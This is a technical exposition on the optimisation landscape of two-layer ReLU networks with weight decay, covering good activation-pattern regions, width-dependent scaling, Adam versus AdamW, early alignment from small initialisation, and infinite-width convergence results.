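For example, suppose the point (1, 0) has the label (1, 0), the point (0, 1) has the label (0, 1), and β = 0.1. The best network has two neurons, each fitting one point, and a loss of 0.19. Both neurons lie in the closure of the pattern that is active on both points, but the best single neuron has a loss of 0.595. A region may therefore need several neurons with the same list of active points. The straight-line argument in the proof of the lemma also fails, because one neuron generally cannot represent every table on the straight line between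 two tables.

Kim and colleagues list convex programs for networks with several outputs and for convolutional networks. But their connectivity result for several outputs describes only paths, and Theorem 1 covers only networks with a single output.

### More than one hidden layer

In a network with two hidden layers, whether a second-layer neuron is active on x_k depends on the first layer's weights as well as its own. The conditions for a fixed activation pattern are therefore not linear inequalities, and the set of weights that satisfy them need not be convex. The predictions involve products of weights from three layers, so using product vectors does not make them linear. The second-layer neurons share the first-layer neurons, so we cannot set a first-layer neuron to zero or move it to another position without affecting the second-layer neurons that use it.

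The convex argument extends to the parallel networks from the previous section, where each separate subnetwork plays the role of a neuron, provided the penalty is adjusted as described there.

Karhadkar and colleagues extend the rank argument to ordinary deep networks with fixed output weights, trained without weight decay. If the last hidden layer has at least n neurons plus a multiple of log(1/ε), and the earlier layers have at least logarithmic width, then all but a fraction ε of the conceivable activation patterns have full rank n. Full rank rules out bad differentiable minima for those patterns. As in the two-layer theorem, the count includes patterns that no network produces.

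Venturi and colleagues prove that linear networks of any depth and layer widths have no spurious valleys under the squared error, so depth alone does not create them.

### Weight decay and output scale that change with width

In Theorem 1, β stays fixed as the width m grows, and the network's output is the unscaled sum of its neurons. In practice, people often divide the output by a power of the width, and they may change the weight decay with the width too. Eshima and Yamada (July 2026) multiply the output by m^(−κ) and set the weight decay to β = m^(−δ). They prove that if δ < κ, the zero network is the only global minimum once the network is wide enough. The result holds for any loss that is finite and convex in the predictions.

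We can see why by dividing every weight by m^(κ/2), which absorbs the factor m^(−κ). The network then has its usual form, with weight decay β·m^κ = m^(κ−δ). If δ is smaller than κ, this effective weight decay grows without limit as m increases, and eventually any neuron adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

In the two-point example, if we divide the output by m and keep β at 0.1, the effective weight decay is 0.1m. The left neuron of the best network disappears at width 10, and the best network is zero from width 20. If we divide by √m instead, the best network is zero from width 400. The general bound in Eshima and Yamada's proof is looser, giving width 32 instead of 20 for division by m.

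Theorem 1 holds under any such schedule, but when the zero network is optimal, all regions are good and the global minimum is useless because it outputs zero on every input. If δ is larger than κ, the effective weight decay goes to zero as the width grows, and the best network approaches the smallest-weight network that fits the data exactly.

Eshima and Yamada trained such networks on a small data set on yacht resistance and on images of handwritten digits. When the weight decay was too strong in the sense of their theorem, stochastic gradient descent drove the weights to zero, as the theorem predicts. Two adaptive optimisers, Adam and AdamW, did not. The yacht runs included a network of width 1,024 trained with AdamW for 100,000 passes through the data and one of width 128 trained with Adam for a million passes. The experiments section gives the condition as δ > a, where a is their notation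 for κ, but the inequality next to it agrees with the theorem.

### Adam and decoupled weight decay

Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's gradient βθ by this estimate, so weights with large gradients decay more slowly. AdamW keeps the penalty out of the loss and shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step.

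Adam with the penalty in the loss has the same stationary points as L, so every result about the landscape still applies. Even so, Adam did not reach the global minimum at zero in Eshima and Yamada's runs, and they leave the explanation open.

AdamW does not minimise L. Adam's division turns a steady non-zero gradient into a step of the same size whatever the gradient's magnitude, so a weight with such a gradient stops moving only when its absolute value is 1/β. This resembles a limit on the largest weight more than a penalty on the sum of squares, which Eshima and Yamada suggest may explain why AdamW avoids the collapse. At β = 0.1 the limit would be 10, while the two-point example needs no weight above about 1.4 for an exact fit. Below such a limit, rescaling or merging neurons has no benefit, so the steps that use weight decay no longer apply.

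## Where gradient descent ends up

Theorem 1 gives the probability that a randomly drawn region is good. Gradient descent starts in a random region but can leave it, because neurons can change their patterns during training. The region where training ends can be better or worse than the one where it began. Even with the same data and width, the outcome can depend on the size of the starting weights.

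### Fixed and changing patterns

In the two-point example, gradient flow from balanced starting weights never changes a neuron's pattern. Take a right neuron with positive output weight, and let p be the length of its product vector and r the remaining error at x = 1. Then

dp/dt = 2p(r − β)

The neuron grows while the error is above β and shrinks once the error is below β, but it never reaches zero in finite time. So if at least one neuron starts with this pattern, the prediction at x = 1 ends at its best value, 1.9. The same holds on the left. If the signs of the weights are random, the probability of reaching the global minimum therefore equals the share of good regions, regardless of the size of the starting weights.

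Patterns do change on most data. ICLR Blogposts train one neuron with a bias on two points, x = −0.2 with label 0.5 and x = 1 with label 1. The neuron's kink starts at x = 0.5, so it is active only on the right-hand point. For example, it could start with an input weight of 0.3, a bias of −0.15 and an output weight of 1. Treating the bias as a second input weight, the error at the right-hand point pushes the input weights in the direction of that point, (1, 1). This also raises their dot product with the left-hand point, (−0.2, 1), because the two points have a dot product of 0.8. Without weight decay, the neuron becomes active on the left-hand point when its input weights reach about (0.56, 0.11). Its prediction on the right is then about 0.74, still short of the label. It goes on to fit both points exactly, which was impossible with its starting pattern. If the inputs were orthogonal, their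 dot product would be zero, so patterns could not improve this way.

In the 20-neuron run by ICLR Blogposts, changes in the activation patterns let the loss fall below the best value possible with the starting patterns. The starting patterns are therefore a poor guide to the final loss of such a run. ICLR Blogposts add that, in general, nobody can predict which patterns gradient descent will end up with.

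### Large starting weights

If m neurons start with weights of typical size m^(−γ), each neuron contributes about m^(−2γ) to the predictions. Changing all the weights by a small fraction c in a coordinated way changes the predictions by about c·m^(1−2γ). When γ is below ½, the factor m^(1−2γ) grows with the width, so in a wide network a tiny change in every weight is enough to fit the data. At m = 10,000 and γ = ¼, the weights have size 0.1 and need to change by only about 1%.

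In this "lazy" regime, the hidden weights barely move before the network fits the data, and most neurons keep their starting patterns. In an ICLR Blogposts experiment with 1,000 neurons and four points on a line, only a few neurons changed their patterns. The network fitted the points closely, but its output between them was completely different from that of the best network, which has a single neuron. Training then became too slow to follow to the end.

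Weight decay takes much longer to reshape the network than gradient descent takes to fit the data. In the four-point experiment by Xu and colleagues, fitting took 447 steps. At their settings (β = 0.002 and step size 0.1), weight decay alone takes 5,000 steps to shrink a product vector by a factor of e. The lengths of the product vectors settled after about 16,000 steps, and their directions kept converging after that. A run without weight decay that started from equally large weights fitted the data just as fast, but its neurons stayed scattered.

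The condition for a global minimum helps explain the slow phase. The sum in that condition is S(u) = Σ_k z_k max(0, u·x_k), where the z_k are now the errors at the current moment of training.

A balanced neuron with direction u and positive output weight follows dp/dt = 2p(S(u) − β), which generalises the equation for the two-point example. Right after fitting, the errors are tiny, so S(u) is far below β in every direction and all neurons shrink. As they shrink, the predictions fall short of the labels and the errors grow, until S(u) reaches β in some directions. Neurons pointing in those directions stop shrinking, while the others turn towards those directions or shrink towards zero. Neurons with negative output weight behave the same way, except that they stop shrinking where S(u) reaches −β.

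Xu and colleagues prove parts of this account for one-dimensional inputs with a bias. In the limit of large width, the network fits the data while the neural tangent kernel, the matrix that controls how fast the errors shrink, stays almost constant. Weight decay leaves a small error, roughly proportional to λ divided by the size of the kernel. The error then grows at the same rate as the kernel decays, provided that activation patterns stay fixed and S(u) is still small at the neurons. They also prove that S(u) generally has at most 4n peaks and troughs, and that neurons near a peak converge to a common direction exponentially fast. The convergence result assumes that the neurons are exactly balanced and that the peak moves slowly and stays inside one region.

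### Why the region count is informative here

If S(u) exceeds β in some direction, the network is not at a global minimum, and a neuron that points in that direction will grow. A wide network whose neurons are still scattered when the slow phase begins probably has a neuron close to that direction, but a narrow network may not. Training therefore plausibly succeeds if the network has a neuron with each required pattern when the slow phase begins. The hidden weights have barely moved from their random start by then, so the chance of this is close to the share of good regions, apart from the effect of the regions' unequal sizes.

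Boursier and colleagues make a similar argument. They describe the inner weights as nearly random when the slow phase begins. They expect training to end at a nearby local minimum, which is probably global if most regions have only global minima. Because this argument is not a proof, they call for a theory of the slow phase. Lemma 1 rules out bad regional minima in a good region, but it does not stop neurons from crossing into a bad region, and neurons turn a great deal during this phase.

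Xu and colleagues do not show that the final directions are those of a global minimum or of the function that generated the labels. In additional runs with targets made of three ReLU pieces, the networks ended with more directions than their targets had.

### Small starting weights

When the starting weights are small, neurons change direction before they fit the data. ICLR Blogposts repeated their run on four points with very small starting weights. During the first half of training, most neurons that were active towards the right converged to the same kink, at −1.3, and the loss hardly fell until after that.

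Theorem 2 of Boursier and colleagues shows that this early alignment can keep a network of any width from reaching a global minimum. Their data have as many points as dimensions, with n = d ≥ 3. Writing e_j for the unit vector along coordinate j, the points lie close to these centres:

x̂₁ = e₁
x̂₂ = (8e₁ − 4e₂ + e₃)/9
x̂₃ = (8e₁ + 4e₂ + e₃)/9
x̂_k = (8e₁ + √17 e_k)/9 for k ≥ 4

All points have length 1, and the labels are y_k = v*·x_k, with v* = (4e₁ + 3e₃)/5. The labels are all positive, between about 0.71 and 0.8, so a single neuron with product vector v* fits the data exactly. The theorem also requires that the matrix H = (1/d) Σ x_k x_kᵀ have distinct eigenvalues and that v* have a component along every eigenvector of H. The data sets that meet these conditions still fill a positive volume, so the result does not depend on one exceptional arrangement of the points.

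Each neuron's input weight vector starts with length α and a uniformly random direction, and its output weight starts at α or −α with equal probability. The theorem assumes that a neuron that becomes inactive on all the data stays inactive. Standard software satisfies this assumption because it sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0.

Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of H. With probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m over the starting directions and signs, the following holds for every ε between 0 and ½. There is a scale α* > 0 such that, if α ≤ α* and λ ≤ μα^ε, gradient flow converges to a network with these properties:

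1. Its mean squared error on the data is at most λ²/μ.
2. It computes max(0, u*·x) for every input x, where u* is a vector close to v* that satisfies H(v* − u*) = λu*/‖u*‖.
3. If m ≥ 2, it is not a global minimum of the loss with weight decay.

The probability comes from requiring at least one neuron to have positive output weight and be active on some data point. A random neuron has positive output weight with probability ½ and is active on some point with probability at least ½, so it fails at least one condition with probability at most ¾. At width ten, the theorem's bound is 94.4%.

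### Why one neuron is not the best

The vector v* needs a third component of 0.6 to raise the predictions at the second and third points. This component adds a lot to the weight decay penalty relative to how much it raises the predictions, because each of these points has a third coordinate of only 1/9. Their second coordinates, −4/9 and 4/9, are much larger in magnitude, but a single linear function cannot use them to raise both predictions because they have opposite signs.

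Two small extra neurons can. A neuron with its product vector along (0, −4, 1) is active on the second point and inactive on the third, and its mirror image along (0, 4, 1) does the reverse. Both output zero at all the other centres. If the data points lie exactly at the centres and weight decay is vanishingly small, the best network has three neurons with positive output weights. Their product vectors in the first three coordinates are about

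(0.8, 0, 0.444), (0, −0.037, 0.009) and (0, 0.037, 0.009)

Their lengths add up to 0.991, compared with 1 for the single neuron. The lower bound from the errors shows that no network does better. Boursier and colleagues prove the third property using a two-neuron network of this type, whose total length is about 0.992 at the centres.

### The three phases of training

*Alignment.* While all the weights are small, the predictions are almost zero and the errors nearly equal the labels. A balanced neuron turns at a speed that does not depend on its size, but its weights need a time of order ln(1/α) to grow from α to a size that affects the predictions, so a smaller α gives it more time to turn. Because all pairs of data points have positive dot products, a neuron with positive output weight that is active on one point also turns towards the others, and soon becomes active on all of them. Such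 neurons line up along γ = (2/d) Σ y_k x_k. Neurons with negative output weight turn away from the data until they are inactive on every point. They then shrink for the rest of training, as do neurons that started out inactive.

After this phase, the network has only neurons that are active on every point and neurons that are active on none. The patterns of the two small extra neurons are gone. A network may therefore start in a good region, with every required pattern, and lose that advantage before it has fitted any data.

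*Growth.* The aligned neurons now grow and turn together. In three dimensions, with the points at the centres, γ is about 5 degrees from e₁ and v* is about 37 degrees from it, so the group has to turn by about 32 degrees. Every neuron in the group is active on every point, so on the data the group computes a single linear function. The sum of the neurons' product vectors comes within α^(ε/2) of v*. Weight decay has little effect because it is weak and this phase is short.

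*Convergence.* Weight decay then brings the error and the penalty into balance. The proof shows that the squared gradient norm is always at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the loss and the best single-neuron loss, so this gap shrinks exponentially fast. This leaves the active neurons too little time to drift apart. They converge to exactly the same direction, and the inactive neurons converge to zero.

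### Usually a saddle

By the zero-neuron test, the limit can be a local minimum only if no neuron has shrunk to zero. For that to happen, every neuron would have to start with positive output weight and be active on some data point. At width 100, the probability of this is below 10^(−30), so the network almost always ends at a saddle.

With the points at the centres, adding a small neuron with positive output weight along (0, −4, 1) would lower the loss. S(u) is about 1.24β in that direction, compared with β in the direction of the single neuron, so the added neuron would grow. Training does not add such a neuron, because the remaining active neurons all point elsewhere and the others are inactive on every point. Even a neuron with the right direction would grow slowly when weight decay is weak. At λ = 10⁻⁵ and step size 0.01, its weights would take about 21 million steps to grow by a factor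 of e.

### Runs at different scales

Boursier and colleagues tested the theorem with 100 neurons, λ = 10⁻⁵ and a step size of 0.01. They used data in 3, 4 and 5 dimensions, generated by adding slight noise to the centres, and trained for up to 100 million passes through the data. They repeated each setting five times and varied the scale α of the starting weights.

All runs fitted the data to a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁸. In five dimensions, the runs from large weights reached this fit after about 10³ passes, while the hidden weights still pointed in all directions. The number of directions fell only after about 10⁷ passes. This delay matches the strength of the penalty, since at these settings weight decay alone shrinks a product vector by a factor of e every 2.5 million steps. In the runs from small weights, the directions narrowed within 10³ passes.

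The runs from large weights ended close to the global minimum, with three neuron directions whose activation patterns matched those of the optimal network. The runs from small weights ended with one direction. In between, the results in five dimensions varied from run to run:

| Starting scale α | Runs ending with one direction | Two directions | Three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴ | 0 | 2 | 3 |
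| 2⁻⁵ | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2⁻⁶ | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The width, data generation method and penalty were the same at every scale, so the difference comes from the starting weights. These runs are the main evidence that the region count is informative for large weights. The coupon bound for five points in five dimensions is 307 neurons, so training succeeded at about a third of the width that guarantees 95% good regions. But the experiment covers only one family of small data sets, and five runs per setting are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

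### How bad the endpoint is

When training starts from small weights, the sum of squared weights ends near 2, which is its value for a network with only the neuron v*. For points at the centres, the best network has a sum of 1.981. With such weak weight decay, nearly all of the loss comes from the penalty, so the small-weight runs end about 1% above the global minimum.

Boursier and colleagues regard Theorem 2 as partly a positive result, because training finds a sparse network that acts as one neuron. This network can also predict better on new inputs. At the input e₃, the neuron v* that generated the labels outputs 0.6. The single-neuron endpoint comes close to this, while the three-neuron network with the lowest loss outputs about 0.46. This advantage depends on the labels having come from one neuron, and the network with the smaller weights may well predict better on other data.

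Early alignment can also keep a very wide network from fitting even simple data. Boursier and Flammarion show this for small starting weights and no weight decay in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024). In their example, the network ends up making the same predictions on the training points as a linear function that does not match the labels. At that point, adding a neuron with a negative output weight raises the loss, whatever the neuron's direction.

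It is not known in general how far from the optimum gradient descent ends up when the loss includes weight decay. Boursier and colleagues believe that the weights are often only slightly larger than necessary.

### Infinitely wide networks

*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves that gradient flow on infinitely wide networks converges to a global minimum under certain conditions, which appears to contradict these failures. The paper averages the outputs of the m neurons and also averages the penalty. Dividing all weights by √m turns this into the sum used here, so the starting weights have size of order m^(−1/2), the borderline case γ = ½. As m goes to infinity, the neurons become a continuous distribution over weights that changes during training.

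Apart from a technical regularity assumption, the main conditions are:

1. A neuron's output and its penalty both grow with the square of its weights, as they do for a ReLU neuron with weight decay.
2. The loss is a smooth convex function of the predictions.
3. A neuron's predictions are a differentiable function of its weights, and the derivative does not jump.
4. The starting distribution has neurons in every direction. More precisely, every continuous path from a small sphere around the origin to a larger one passes through the distribution.
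5. The distribution converges as training time goes to infinity.

The limit is then a global minimum. The loss of finite networks also approaches the lowest possible value as width and training time go to infinity, in either order. The argument is the same as for large starting weights. If the distribution approached a point that is not optimal, neurons in some direction would grow and move the distribution away from that point. Condition 4 ensures that such neurons exist, and the smooth motion in condition 3 keeps all directions covered throughout training.

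No finite network satisfies condition 4, and the theorem does not give a sufficient width or training time. Chizat and Bach also assume condition 5, which they consider unlikely to fail but could not prove in the cases of interest. In their experiments a moderate width was enough. Without weight decay, networks with 10 and 100 neurons learned a target made of four ReLU neurons, while one with five neurons failed.

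The ReLU network in its usual form violates condition 3, so Chizat and Bach fix the output signs and replace each input weight by the signed square θ|θ| of a new parameter θ. Penalizing the sum of the θ² then penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the input weights instead of the length of a product vector, so the global minimum can be a different network. They also assume that the inputs have a probability density, which rules out a finite training set.

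On a finite training set, the jump in the ReLU's derivative can leave some directions with no neurons. Consider neurons with positive output weight near the edge of the cone where a neuron is inactive on all the data. Neurons just inside the edge get no gradient from the data and do not turn. A neuron just outside is active on one data point, and if that point's label is positive, it turns the neuron away from the edge at a speed that does not go to zero as the neuron gets closer to the edge. A gap therefore opens immediately, even with infinitely many neurons. With a smooth activation, the speed would change gradually across the edge, and no gap could open in finite time.

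Theorem 2 and the infinite-width theorem also take their limits in different orders. Chizat and Bach fix the starting distribution, including its scale, and then let the width grow. Boursier and colleagues first draw m neurons and then choose the scale α*, which depends on the directions and signs of those neurons. With more neurons, some start closer to the edge of a region, and the combined output of all the neurons, of order mα², is larger, so α* may shrink towards zero as the width grows. Theorem 2 covers networks of every width, but it does not give one scale that works for all of them, so it does not describe an infinitely wide network with a fixed starting scale.

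This second explanation does not apply to the failure without weight decay. In *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, training fails below an initialization scale that depends only on the data, not on the width. This result is compatible with the infinite-width theorems only because they assume a differentiable activation or infinitely many data points.
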